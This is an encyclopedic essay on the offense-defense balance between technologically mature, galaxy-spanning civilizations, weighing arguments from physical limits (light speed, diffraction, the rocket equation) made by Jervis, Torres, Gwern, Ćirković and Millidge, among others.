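# Whether physical law or intelligence sets the balance between offense and defense at technological maturity

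## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The offense-defense balance, a concept from international relations, compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those the defender uses to prevent it. Conditions are offense-dominant when attacking takes fewer resources than defending, and defense-dominant when defending takes fewer. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why conquest was easy in some periods and nearly impossible in others. Most of their cases involve states that shared one planet and whose weapons were still improving.

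A small and more speculative body of writing applies the concept to the far future. Its writers suppose that two rivals, usually civilizations that occupy many star systems or whole galaxies, have each developed every useful technology that physics allows, and they ask whether attack or defense would then take fewer resources. Nobody knows what the rivals' weapons would look like, so these writers reason from the limits that any weapon has to obey, about which a good deal is known.

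### The balance as a ratio of costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave the concept its standard form in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. In his account, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separated two questions. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. The other is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to absorb the other side's attack. The answers often favor the same side, but the first mainly affects arms races and the second affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

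Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. They assumed that both sides choose the best strategy open to them, so a general's blunder does not change the balance.

Suppose a defender uses 100 units of energy to guard a star system. If an attacker needs 300 units to overcome the guard, the ratio of the attacker's energy to the defender's is 3, and the defense has the advantage. If the attacker needs only 50 units, the ratio is 0.5, and the offense has the advantage. Analysts of missile defense often use a related figure, the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of stopping one more weapon divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. A high cost-exchange ratio favors the attacker, and the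 figure covers only the next weapon rather than the whole campaign.

The 3 in the example matches a military rule of thumb, repeated in Lohn (2025), *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, that an invading force must be three times as large as the defending one. Lohn adds that many people believe the opposite about cyber conflict. He also warns that writers use "the balance" for several things, including the resources each side spends, the extent of damage, the stability of a rivalry and the power to coerce, and he doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. The resources each side spends are still the most convenient measure for the far future, because they can be counted in energy and mass when there are no prices. Beren (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge about war between galaxies, counts them this way.

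Beren recommends that a threatened civilization scatter itself over billions of moving habitats, but concedes that scattering wastes energy and slows communication, so the civilization's largest minds would think more slowly than they would in a dense core. These losses, which Beren does not quantify, are easy to undercount, but they belong in the denominator as much as the defender's lasers do.

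This kind of ratio is also specific to a particular pair of rivals and a particular territory. The online essay *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* contrasts it with the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which is a property of the whole world. The balance between two neighboring star systems could therefore differ from the balance between two distant galaxies, even with identical weapons.

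### Three things an attacker might want

Jervis, like Glaser and Kaufmann, mostly had taking territory in mind. For a civilization with far greater powers of destruction, other aims are worth considering too, and each requires a different amount of spending by the attacker. The table extends the example above, holding the defender's spending at 100 units. The figures for the attacker's spending are invented and only illustrate how much the answer can vary with the attacker's aim.

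| Aim of the attack | The attacker succeeds when | Cost of attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying resources | The defender can no longer use them | 50 | 0.5 |
| Seizing resources | The attacker holds them in usable condition | 300 | 3 |
| Wiping out the defender | No part of the defending civilization survives | 2,000 | 20 |

Destruction is the easiest aim for an attacker, who only has to deliver enough energy to the right place. To seize something, the attacker has to arrive with a working force, slow down, beat defenders who have their industry nearby, and avoid ruining what it came to take. To wipe out the defender, the attacker has to find every refuge, including those built to stay hidden. Beren reaches different conclusions about these aims within a single scenario, judging that a surprise attack could cripple a careless galactic civilization but that completely exterminating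 a prepared one is extremely unlikely.

The three can also coincide. If a species lives on a single planet, an attack that destroys the planet also wipes out the species, which has none of the refuges that otherwise make extermination so difficult.

The attacker's motive also matters, because the ratio compares the resources that attack and defense require but doesn't measure whether an attack is worthwhile. If the star system in the example is worth 200 units to its conqueror, a campaign that uses 300 is a net loss even when it succeeds. An attacker who wants the system destroyed, out of hatred or fear of what its owners may do later, may accept that loss. Writers who disagree about which side physics favors may be assuming different aims for the attacker, so this is worth checking first.

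### Maturity and parity

Technological maturity is the state in which a civilization has developed every useful technology that physics allows. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes it in a discussion of Millidge's essay as the point at which nothing of meaningful use is left to invent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* records the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that, if scientific and technological efforts do not cease, civilization will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that are obtainable. A civilization that dies out or stops those efforts too early would never reach maturity.

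A civilization's size is a separate matter. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by the energy they use. A type I civilization draws on the resources of a planet, type II on the output of a star, and type III, also called Kardashev III, on the output of a galaxy.

Parity is the assumption that both sides have equal technology and roughly equal resources. Beren takes "roughly" to mean within a factor of ten or so in stars, mass and energy. Maturity makes equal technology more plausible, since a latecomer can catch up with a leader that can't advance any further. It doesn't make equal resources more plausible, because two civilizations with the same technology can still control very different numbers of stars. The one with more resources may win under an unfavorable ratio simply by using more of them than its rival can.

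### The argument from physics

Jervis named technology and geography as the two main determinants of the balance, and technology has shifted it back and forth for centuries. He quotes the historian John Nef on how this happened in Europe: fortresses improved faster than the means of destroying them in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, firearms gave attackers new advantages from the end of the fifteenth, and after about 1660 the defense recovered much of what it had lost. Each shift followed a change in weapons or fortifications. At technological maturity no more such changes will come, but geography will still affect the balance.

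1. At technological maturity each side has every useful technology that physics allows, so neither can win by inventing something the other lacks.
2. Under parity the two sides also command about the same energy and matter.
3. Both sides use what they have about as well as anyone could.
4. Any remaining difference between the cost of attack and the cost of defense must therefore come from physical constants, the layout of space and the resources that it contains.

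The third step, which often goes unstated, is to assume that civilizations use their best strategy, as Glaser and Kaufmann assumed of ordinary states. Beren makes part of this assumption explicit by requiring that attacker and defender be "equally capable and paranoid". The assumption matters a lot because civilizations with the same knowledge may not be equally prepared. A galaxy that keeps its industry in Dyson spheres, vast arrays of energy collectors around stars, could lose most of it to a surprise attack, while a galaxy with the same technology and a more cautious layout would lose little.

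Even if physics fixes the balance, the balance could differ with distance, aim and level of spending. The question "does physics favor the attacker?" would then have an answer in each particular case but no single answer overall.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make a related argument about a much nearer future in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They study what happens as it becomes cheaper to train an AI model to a given level of performance. The developers who spend most usually stay ahead, and can use their better models to defend against people who misuse weaker ones. Their lead shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling beyond which further improvement brings little. For example, programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later leaders could be only slightly more accurate than their competitors. Pilz,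 Heim and Brown write that the offense-defense balance "may be particularly decisive" at that point, because without a lead to rely on, the feasibility of defense depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense.

That is a simple version of the argument's first step, though the setting differs. Pilz and colleagues consider a few rich developers who face many irresponsible or malicious users, and they note that the developers could still defend themselves at the ceiling by running more copies of their models, or faster ones. Parity rules out that defense. They also observe that in zero-sum contests a leader may keep winning with only a marginal advantage. Two rivals that are only close to maturity may therefore not behave like mature ones, so the argument is safest when confined to the end state.

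### The limits that remain

Five physical limits do most of the work in the debate.

- **The speed of light:** No signal, beam or object can outrun light, so every view of a distant rival is out of date and every attack takes time to arrive.
- **Conservation of energy:** Nobody can create energy, so a weapon can release only what its makers put into it or what the target already held.
- **The second law of thermodynamics:** Any machine that does work gives off waste heat, which it must eventually shed and which a sensor may detect.
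- **Diffraction:** A beam spreads, and an image blurs, by an amount that grows with wavelength and distance and shrinks as the mirror or lens gets wider.
- **The rocket equation:** A rocket that carries its own propellant needs a starting mass that rises exponentially with the change in speed it has to make.

Under the rocket equation, the ratio of a ship's starting mass to its final mass is e^(Δv/v), where Δv is the change in speed and v is the speed of the exhaust. A ship must start with about 20 times its final mass to change its speed by three times the exhaust speed, and about 400 times to change it by six. Beren points out that lasers at home could push a ship up to speed without any propellant, but with no lasers at its destination, the ship would have to carry its own fuel for braking. An object built to destroy by impact doesn't need to brake, which is one reason destroying and seizing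 require such different amounts of resources.

Lohn argues, about cyber conflict, that even an extremely advanced intelligence would face hard limits. It could not guess a random password faster than its computing power allows, or steal data faster than the connection carries it. He thinks such an intelligence is more likely to invalidate the assumptions behind a limit than to break the limit itself. The laser push gets around the rocket equation in this way, because the equation assumes that a ship carries propellant and a ship pushed by a laser doesn't need to.

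A physical limit also does not always favor the same side. The speed of light would help an attacker who fired a laser at the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy, because no warning could arrive before the beam. But it would also help the defender. Light takes about 2.5 million years to travel between the two galaxies, so the attacker's information about the target would be about 5 million years old when the beam arrived. The attacker could still hit a star, whose path is predictable, but a habitat that had changed its orbit at random could be almost anywhere.

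All this assumes physics as currently understood. Beren excludes faster-than-light travel, wormholes, time travel and unlimited energy because "all bets" would be off with any of them. The essay also sets aside espionage, cyber warfare, propaganda and diplomacy. That omission is larger than it looks, because skill might matter more than energy in these areas.

### What depends on the answer

Offense dominance gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Jervis argued that it also makes the security dilemma most severe. In this dilemma, the steps one state takes to become safer make others less safe. When offense has the advantage, even a state that only wants to keep what it has may find that attacking is the best way to do so. Before 1914, European governments expected the next war to be short, with few losses, and both sides believed that the first to move could disrupt the other's mobilization.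 Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but by then their belief had already helped cause the war.

Destruction that takes few resources does not always have this effect. A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the enemy before it acts, and a second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. Jervis held that nuclear weapons make defense impossible but produce much the same result as defense dominance, because each side can keep a second strike in reserve and an attacker can expect to be destroyed in turn. It is much less clear whether that threat would restrain an attacker in Andromeda, whom the retaliation would reach some 5 million years after it fired.

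Defense dominance, by contrast, preserves the existing distribution of resources, however it came about. Jervis noted that where defenses go up quickly, an aggressor may be able to keep the territory taken in an initial victory. Wiblin infers that, in the long term, violence would not be worthwhile and whoever settled a galaxy first would probably keep it. That outcome would be peaceful but hard to correct if the first settlers were cruel.

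Writers on the subject hold four main positions. Some argue that physics favors the attacker, because destroying a thing takes less energy and precision than protecting it. Beren and Wiblin think physics favors a prepared defender, because the attacker has to cross enormous distances and rely on old information. Others think there is no single balance, because it varies with the domain of conflict and how much the two sides have already invested. The fourth position is that intelligence and organization still decide the outcome at maturity, because rivals with the same technology can differ in how well they use it.

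## The view that destruction is cheaper than protection

The case for the attacker starts from the fact that most things are easier to break than to keep working. A machine works in only a few of the possible arrangements of its parts. A device with 100 parts, each of which can be in any of ten positions, has 10^100 possible arrangements. If it works in only one of them, the defender has to preserve that one, while an attacker succeeds by putting it in any of the others. People who hold this view apply the same reasoning to cities, habitats and living bodies.

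The count of broken and intact arrangements is correct, but it leaves out the energy needed to move the parts. A steel vault has far more broken arrangements than intact ones, yet it takes a lot of explosive to open. The count therefore doesn't show whether thermodynamics makes destruction easier than protection, because that depends on energy.

The attacker also chooses when and where to strike. If a civilization has 100 sites and its rival can send ten units of force against any of them, the defender needs ten units at every site, or 1,000 in all, unless reinforcements can arrive in time, and they take years to travel between stars.

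If one hit can destroy the target, the defense must also be nearly perfect. If it has a 99 percent chance of stopping each incoming weapon, independently of the others, the chance that at least one weapon out of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. To bring that chance down to 1 percent, the defense would have to stop 99.99 percent of them. *Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, takes this point from a novel by Orson Scott Card, in which a young strategist reasons that an enemy who loses 99 squadrons out of 100 can still devastate the Earth with the last one. The reasoning depends on everything of value being in one place. It applies much less to a civilization spread over billions of habitats, as Beren recommends.

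### Why distant colonies might fear each other

An advantage for the attacker would matter little if nobody wanted to attack. The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* that settling space would itself create the motive, even if humanity never met another civilization. Torres's summary in Nautilus (2018) sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

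1. **Colonies diverge.** Natural selection in new environments, and people's deliberate changes to their own bodies and brains, produce new species with their own languages, religions and governments.
2. **They stop trusting each other.** Each species finds the others' intentions hard to read and may doubt that the others are conscious at all. The security dilemma then takes hold even among peaceful neighbors.
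3. **No central authority can step in.** Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that people could escape mutual fear by accepting a ruler with a monopoly on force. But a ruler's orders would take 20 years to reach a planet 20 light-years away, and a ship at a quarter of light speed would take about 80.
4. **Deterrence fails.** With perhaps billions of species in existence, a victim could not reliably tell who had attacked it, so the threat of retaliation would not be credible.
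5. **Weapons outpace defenses.** Torres mentions redirected asteroids, lasers, "sun guns" and even a particle accelerator that destroys the universe. Defenses have often lagged behind weapons, and a civilization has to be vulnerable only briefly to be annihilated.

Torres concludes that even a peaceful civilization might strike first at a neighbor that could become dangerous later, and that humanity should delay colonizing space as long as possible. *The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book, also argues against starting colonization, at least until people can show that constraints on suffering would hold.

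In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), an essay on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher reads the argument as supporting only the modest conclusion that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war. He suspects that isolation would make war less likely, since colonies 200 light-years apart that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight over. This is a good reply to the idea of a war for resources, but it is weaker against a war that starts from fear, because a frightened neighbor attacks to remove a future danger, even if it wants nothing the victim owns.

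Torres's claim about weapons and defenses bears most directly on the offense-defense balance, but technological maturity undermines that claim. Defenses lag when someone invents a weapon before anyone has invented a defense against it. At maturity this lag is over, because the defense either already exists or is physically impossible.

*Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* (Remmelt, 2023), a post on an online forum, presents Forrest Landry's argument that either Earth or a Mars colony would "for sure" strike the other first. Landry holds that limits on communication would make the two planets' cultures and weapons drift apart over hundreds or thousands of years. Neither planet could know what the other had built, only that the other could destroy it without warning.

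Several forum members thought this far too confident. Larks pointed out that messages between Britain and Australia long took months to arrive, without any sign that Australians wanted to attack Britain, and that Mars is close enough for weapons inspectors to visit. Landry replied that technology changed slowly then and that neither country could have wiped out the other. Daniel_Eth made an objection that matters more here, that if humanity reaches technological maturity before a Mars colony can support itself, hardly any new technology will be left for the two planets to develop separately. Neither planet would have to fear a new invention, because each would know every weapon the other could build. Some of Landry's uncertainty would remain, since they might not know how many weapons the other had built or where it kept them.

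### Weapons from ordinary industry

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that a civilization spread across the solar system would have terrible weapons even if it never set out to build any. Kenneth Roy (2020) lists the examples in a review of the book. People who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also direct one toward it. A country that can put solar power stations and factories in orbit can also put large weapons there, within minutes of any point on the ground. Building habitats and making planets livable both involve energies suitable for war. Bleddyn Bowen, a specialist in space warfare who doesn't accept all of Deudney's arguments, also singles out control of asteroids and comets as a significant threat to life on Earth.

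Asteroids are attractive as weapons because the attacker only has to change their orbits and doesn't have to supply most of the impact energy. Another Nautilus essay reports Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter's point that the Earth's gravity would speed up anything thrown at it. A rock that falls from far away arrives at 11 kilometers per second or more, with at least 15 times the energy of its own weight in TNT.

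The defender can push the asteroid too, and often needs a smaller push. By a simple straight-line estimate, an asteroid that would have missed the Earth by a million kilometers needs a change in speed of about 3 meters per second, ten years ahead, to hit it. Moving the asteroid off target again by the radius of the Earth takes about 2 centimeters per second if the defender also has ten years, and about 20 if the defender has only one. The attacker gains the advantage only when the defender notices very late or cannot reach the asteroid. The Space Review judges asteroids poorly suited as weapons, and Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* (2024) also rejects the threat. Deudney's essay *Planet wars* proposes a political remedy, in which a single agency with a narrow mission would handle the risky activities and private actors would be barred from them.

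A light object can do as much damage as a heavy one if it moves fast enough. A 100-tonne space shuttle at a tenth of light speed would carry about 4.5 × 10^19 joules, equal to some 11 billion tons of TNT. Its impact would be an enormous disaster, but would release thousands of times less energy than the usual estimates for the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Roy thinks Deudney overstates his case but still warns that such a shuttle would be a "planet killer", which is an exaggeration.

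Gwern considers larger relativistic projectiles, which are objects fired at a large fraction of light speed to destroy by impact. One example is a billion tons of ice at half the speed of light. Its energy is about 1.4 × 10^28 joules, or what the Sun gives off in 36 seconds, so a civilization that uses the whole output of a star could launch many of them. Gwern also imagines throwing moons. Neptune's moon Triton at the same speed would carry about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 25,000 years. The energy needed to launch a relativistic projectile therefore ranges from trivial to prohibitive for such a civilization, depending on the projectile's size. Both energy figures are minimums because they assume that the launcher wastes no energy.

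### Whether the victim could see the attack and respond

Gwern identifies four conditions that made a nuclear first strike tempting early in the Cold War. Attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nobody could guard against them, and nobody would see them early enough to respond. Gwern argues that space meets all four conditions better than Earth does. An attacker could approach from any direction, since space has no chokepoints to defend. It could push a comet out of the target's own Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, which contains an estimated 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometers across. It could coat a projectile in soot to make it harder for telescopes to see. If the defender blew the projectile up, the same mass would keep coming in pieces.

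The claim about the pieces holds only if the projectile is intercepted near its target. If it breaks up two days before impact and its pieces fly sideways at 100 meters per second, they end up about 17,000 kilometers from the original path, more than the width of the Earth, so they would miss. But a projectile moving at half the speed of light is 26 billion kilometers away two days before impact, and the defender would need sensors and weapons at that distance.

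Gwern expects the defender to win against ordinary warships. Telescopes would spot a fleet from very far away, and the ships could carry little armor and would struggle to shed the heat from the defender's lasers. A planet has rock to dig into and oceans to absorb heat. An asteroid armed with a laser might do better than a fleet, because it succeeds if it survives until impact, even if it loses every exchange of fire. Gwern says it is "not clear" who would win that contest, then assumes the pessimistic answer for the rest of the essay. The essay's main claim, that pre-emptive strikes are "nigh-guaranteed", depends on this assumption.

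A commenter raised a similar objection to Landry's argument in the LessWrong discussion of the Mars essay, writing that a planet would see approaching weapons in advance, so neither side would gain by striking first. A nuclear missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, but a weapon that leaves Mars at 20 kilometers per second would need about a month to reach the Earth even when the planets are closest. Another commenter countered that a single ship could release thousands of warheads and decoys at once, too many to shoot down, or spread a deadly virus first. The reply was that the ship would have to be either invisible or extremely fast, and that these requirements conflict because reaching such a speed takes so much energy. The original commenter conceded that weapons near light speed might be unstoppable.

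A victim that sees an attack coming a month ahead may still be destroyed, but it has time to launch its own weapons before the attack arrives. This removes much of the reason to strike first, even if protection takes as many resources as before.

Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb through satellite tracking and the isotopes in its fallout. Gwern points out that a comet from the victim's own Kuiper Belt would have no such signature, and that an attacker could steal one from a third star system to shift the blame. This is a serious problem for deterrence among many civilizations, but if there are only two rivals, as the parity assumption supposes, the victim has only one suspect.

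### Ćirković's reply

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres, who had written of weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy released by converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. Including dark matter would raise the figure roughly tenfold. No known natural process releases that much energy, and the job would take tens or hundreds of millions of years. This is a convincing argument that literally destroying a galaxy is infeasible, but it doesn't rule out killing everyone in one, which wouldn't require moving the stars.

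Ćirković also thinks that distance makes interstellar war nearly impossible between factions with similar technology. The defenders of a planetary system would have an "overwhelming advantage", by orders of magnitude, in reconnaissance, logistics and the ability to concentrate their forces. They could destroy anything worth stealing before they lost it, and an attacker seeking resources could take them from billions of undefended stars instead. He acknowledges that nobody has seriously studied the strategy of such a war, and he gives no calculation for the orders of magnitude. His reasons apply mainly to expeditions and not to relativistic projectiles, so his case against conquest is stronger than his case against destruction.

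He also objects that Torres treats Mars, the nearest stars and other galaxies as if they posed the same problem. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades to nearby stars, delays he compares to those of ancient empires. He accepts that some of Torres's consequences follow, but only when messages take thousands of years or more. Torres's doubts about a central authority are therefore stronger for a galaxy than for Mars.

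### The figures an attacker's case needs

Supporters of this view are right that mature civilizations could build hugely destructive weapons, that no government could police a galaxy, and that a victim with many rivals might not know which one had attacked it. These facts explain why war might be terrible or hard to deter, but they don't settle whether attack takes fewer resources than defense. The claim that nobody could see or stop an attack is strongest for projectiles near light speed, but even there supporters assume it more than they prove it.

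Anyone who thinks that physics favors the attacker has to show that this holds even against a defender who has prepared, with scattered habitats, distant sensors and weapons ready to fire. Suppose that each projectile takes 1 unit of energy to launch and one in 100 gets through, so the attacker uses 100 units per hit. If the hit destroys a planet that holds everything its owners have, they lose far more than the attacker used. If it destroys a habitat that takes 20 units to replace, and the defender used another 30 to stop the other 99 projectiles, the defender loses 50 units to the attacker's 100. These numbers are invented. A real estimate would need the energy required to launch a projectile, the share of projectiles a good defense can stop, and the resources that defense requires.

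## The view that distance protects the defender

Ćirković thought distance gives defenders an overwhelming advantage, but he didn't calculate it. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) tries to calculate it one weapon at a time. He warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics, and a few of his figures need correcting.

In Millidge's scenario, a civilization in the Andromeda galaxy attacks one in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Each fills its galaxy, has reached technological maturity and acts more or less as one. He chose neighboring galaxies because the short distance gives the attacker nearly the best possible chance. He still concludes that the attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than a prepared defender. The war would last for millions or billions of years and leave both sides permanently poorer.

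### Lasers that are hard to aim

The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser powered by stars. Machinery around each star collects its light, and transmitters around many stars fire in sync at one point in the other galaxy. Millidge expects about 99.9 percent of the power to arrive because the space between galaxies is so empty. He estimates the total power at 10^35 watts, roughly 1 percent of the Milky Way's starlight. The beams would focus it on a spot a few hundred kilometers in radius.

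Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, so this beam would do it in about a thousandth of a second. Millidge gives 10 microseconds, and Wiblin, who presented the argument in a 2026 video, gives "a few microseconds", but both figures result from division errors. An unsigned online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also points out that the transmitting array would have to be far wider than the thousands of kilometers Millidge allows.

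The beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have to aim it with information 5 million years old, so a habitat could escape by changing its orbit. It would have to move far enough that the attacker couldn't destroy it by spreading the beam over every place it could be. By a simple straight-line estimate, a habitat that changes its speed by 1 meter per second drifts about 160 billion kilometers in 5 million years, a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That isn't enough, because the full 10^35 watts spread over the area it could have reached would still be about 900 times as strong as sunlight at the Earth. A change of 100 meters per second dilutes the beam to about a tenth of sunlight, which fits Millidge's description of a death ray reduced to "moderate warming". A habitat with its own engines could easily make that change, so this part of his argument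 holds up well.

Millidge also suggests sheltering important equipment behind a black hole, which would swallow any beam aimed straight at it. The critique objects that a black hole bends passing light toward the space behind it. This is correct, so an attacker could aim slightly to one side and still hit the equipment. Anything vital that cannot move would need a shield instead. Millidge thinks such a shield is possible, but it might require solar masses of material and a cooling system larger than the Earth's orbit.

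### Projectiles that can steer and ships that must brake

To hit a moving target, the attacker needs a weapon that can locate its target in flight. A relativistic projectile can carry sensors and small thrusters. It flies toward a region of the other galaxy, surveys the defender's habitats during the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of flight, and then steers toward one until impact. Millidge favors medium-sized projectiles that would split into many small warheads near their destination. He thinks an attacker could send trillions or even quintillions of projectiles using a moderate share of its galaxy's energy.

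Because projectiles travel slower than light, the defender gets some warning. A defender who sees one leave Andromeda at 90 percent of light speed has about 280,000 years to prepare, slightly more than the 250,000 that Millidge and Wiblin give. Decades or centuries may remain if the defender first notices the projectile in the thin halo of gas and stars around the galaxy, and only minutes or hours remain if the defender first notices it at the edge of the target's planetary system.

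The attacker would therefore try to hide its projectiles. It could keep them cold and dark, send their waste heat backward in a narrow beam, and launch them amid the glare of its ordinary industry. The defender would watch with telescopes and probes spread far outside its galaxy, and might scatter dust along the likely routes to damage the projectiles and light them up. Millidge expects the defender to do better but does not think that is guaranteed.

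Instead of destroying a projectile, a defender who spots it can use lasers to blind its sensors and push it off course by burning material off its surface. Millidge expects this to take much less energy than the launch did. The projectile can dodge at random, but it will eventually run out of propellant, while the lasers can keep firing.

The number of projectiles is a bigger problem for the defender. Millidge estimates that a laser defense built around a star could engage hundreds or thousands of projectiles per second. At a thousand per second, one installation would need about 32 years to engage a trillion projectiles and about 32 million years to engage a quintillion. The defender might own billions of installations, but only those within range of the target could help.

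This defense is also vulnerable to lasers, because installations around stars follow predictable paths and would be among the first things the attacker's beams hit. Millidge recommends a redundant network of defensive lasers spread throughout the galaxy. To survive the opening strike, most of them would have to move and carry their own fuel, and they would probably be less powerful than lasers that draw on a star.

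Invasion ships are the least promising weapon because they have to slow down. A ship that brakes with rockets points its exhaust at the defender for thousands of years, and one that brakes by dragging a magnetic sail through thin gas gives off radiation that the defender can see. Ships that survive face a defender whose supplies arrive from nearby factories in decades or centuries, while their own would take millions of years. Millidge would therefore send ships only after a long bombardment had wrecked the defender's sensors. The ships would be small probes that used the debris to copy themselves and eventually built lasers inside the defender's galaxy, where aiming delays are hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions.

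A capable attacker would combine all three weapons, in roughly this order:

1. It maps the defender's galaxy for millions of years and watches how its installations move.
2. It launches projectiles early enough to arrive at the same moment as the laser beams.
3. The lasers hit stars, planets and anything near the central black hole, while the projectiles hit mobile factories, sensors and defensive lasers.
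4. It keeps firing without knowing the results, because the light from the first strike takes 2.5 million years to get back.
5. It sends in the probes once the defenses have worn down.

The second step has a drawback that Millidge doesn't discuss. Projectiles traveling at 90 percent of light speed would have to leave about 280,000 years before the laser beams, and if the defender notices them on the way, the lasers will no longer come as a surprise. The attacker may therefore have to choose between surprise and using both weapons.

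### The defender's program

The defender's main precaution is to keep nothing important in a predictable place. Large structures randomly change orbit every few thousand years. The defender takes its stars apart and gives the hydrogen to billions of moving habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years. It treats whatever has to stay near a star or black hole as expendable. For example, if it draws energy from the central black hole, it beams the power to minds housed elsewhere.

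The rest of the program assumes that some attacks will succeed. The defender keeps spare factories on obscure orbits, switched off and cold, so that it can rebuild, and spare sensors so that it can still see after the first strike. It stores copies of its minds far apart and sends patrols to search the galaxy for probes that have started to multiply. Millidge compares attacking such a galaxy to "trying to punch holes in a fog". The defender also keeps enough weapons for a second strike, which Wiblin values mainly because it would increase an attacker's losses.

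In a 2023 interview with Wiblin, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, gave a more general reason for keeping spares. He suspects that civilizations collapse through bad luck rather than decay that builds up with age. He thinks the best protection is to have several civilizations, so that if one fails, the others can resettle its space.

A civilization that relies on distance for defense has to scatter in advance, because lasers would arrive before it knew of any threat. It therefore bears the heavy burden of wasted energy, slower minds, and extra fuel burned on changes of orbit, even if no attack ever comes.

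### Young civilizations and near neighbors

Millidge's conclusion applies only to a defender who has followed this program. He thinks a young or inexperienced civilization could be destroyed with so few resources that attacking it might be worthwhile, which would give a hostile neighbor a reason to strike before it matured. Distance limits this opportunity too. An attacker in Andromeda would see a young civilization in the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and even a laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the civilization would have had 5 million years to prepare. A nearby attacker is more dangerous, as is one that fires at any planet with life without waiting for signs of technology.

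The defender's advantage also grows with distance. Millidge thinks attack eventually becomes infeasible between groups of galaxies tens of millions of light-years apart. He finds the two sides "much more finely balanced" between neighboring stars, with only a small advantage for the defender. At that range the attacker's information is only years or centuries old, and its projectiles are harder to detect inside a crowded galaxy than in the empty space around it.

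In the earlier estimate for lasers, a habitat that changes its speed by 100 meters per second defeats a whole galaxy's lasers fired from 2.5 million light-years away. The same maneuver would fail against a single star's laser fired from 10 light-years away. The attacker's information would be 20 years old when its beam arrived, and in that time the habitat would have drifted only about 63 million kilometers. The output of one star like the Sun, spread over every place the habitat could have reached, would still be more than 20 times as strong as sunlight at the Earth.

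This limit matters because Millidge treats each galaxy as a unified civilization, and real ones may not stay unified. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and Torres expects colonies to grow apart over much shorter distances. Sandberg notes a similar problem for a civilization spanning many galaxies, where one side might need a billion years to tell the other what deals it had made with aliens, so the two could make inconsistent promises. If a galaxy broke up into factions, they would fight at short distances, where the defender has the least protection.

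### What others build on the conclusion

Wiblin expects a stable patchwork of galaxies, each still held by its first settlers. He contrasts this with the "Dark Forest" of science fiction, where every civilization fears all the others. He argues that even an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would make more by converting its own galaxy and staying there than by invading its neighbors. An attacker driven by hatred or ideology might still fight, but it would risk intervention by others who saw the war, and could often get what it wanted with fewer resources through negotiation or trade.

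If galaxies almost never change hands, the period of settlement almost entirely determines who holds them. Wiblin expects that period to last only a few million years, so what people do in the next few centuries could have permanent effects. Millidge allows for short wars early in a galaxy's history, when two groups of colonizers arrive at about the same time. Neither group would yet have built up its defenses. The patchwork could therefore begin violently even if the argument about mature galaxies is right.

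Both writers add that humanity is badly exposed today because everyone lives on a planet whose path is predictable. Wiblin thinks an attack in the next 1,000 years is unlikely. None has come in the past billion years, which he takes as good evidence that no genocidal galactic civilization is nearby. This evidence may be weaker than he suggests, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had been spared.

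In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses defense dominance as part of his argument that present choices could have lasting effects. Many people expect such effects to fade over long periods, as they usually have in the past, but MacAskill says the causes of that constant change could end. At technological maturity, no new invention would upset the existing order, and leaders who lived indefinitely or could design their successors would not lose control through death. Rival powers would still be a threat, but a group could be safe from them if it dominated everyone else or if defense were so strong that the balance of power never shifted.

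In space, such a balance would preserve the initial division of star systems. But that requires a strong defense between neighboring stars, where Millidge finds defense weakest. His argument supports permanent borders between galaxies much better than it supports them within a galaxy.

### Soft targets, rich attackers and missing weapons

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives one of the few explicit probabilities. In an online discussion of "locusts", hypothetical civilizations that want only to grow and consume, he wrote that the dynamics of space combat are unclear but that defense dominance is "perhaps like 80%" likely. By defense dominance he meant roughly that whoever reaches resources first can defend them from others with little effort. The figure is a personal judgment, not the result of a calculation.

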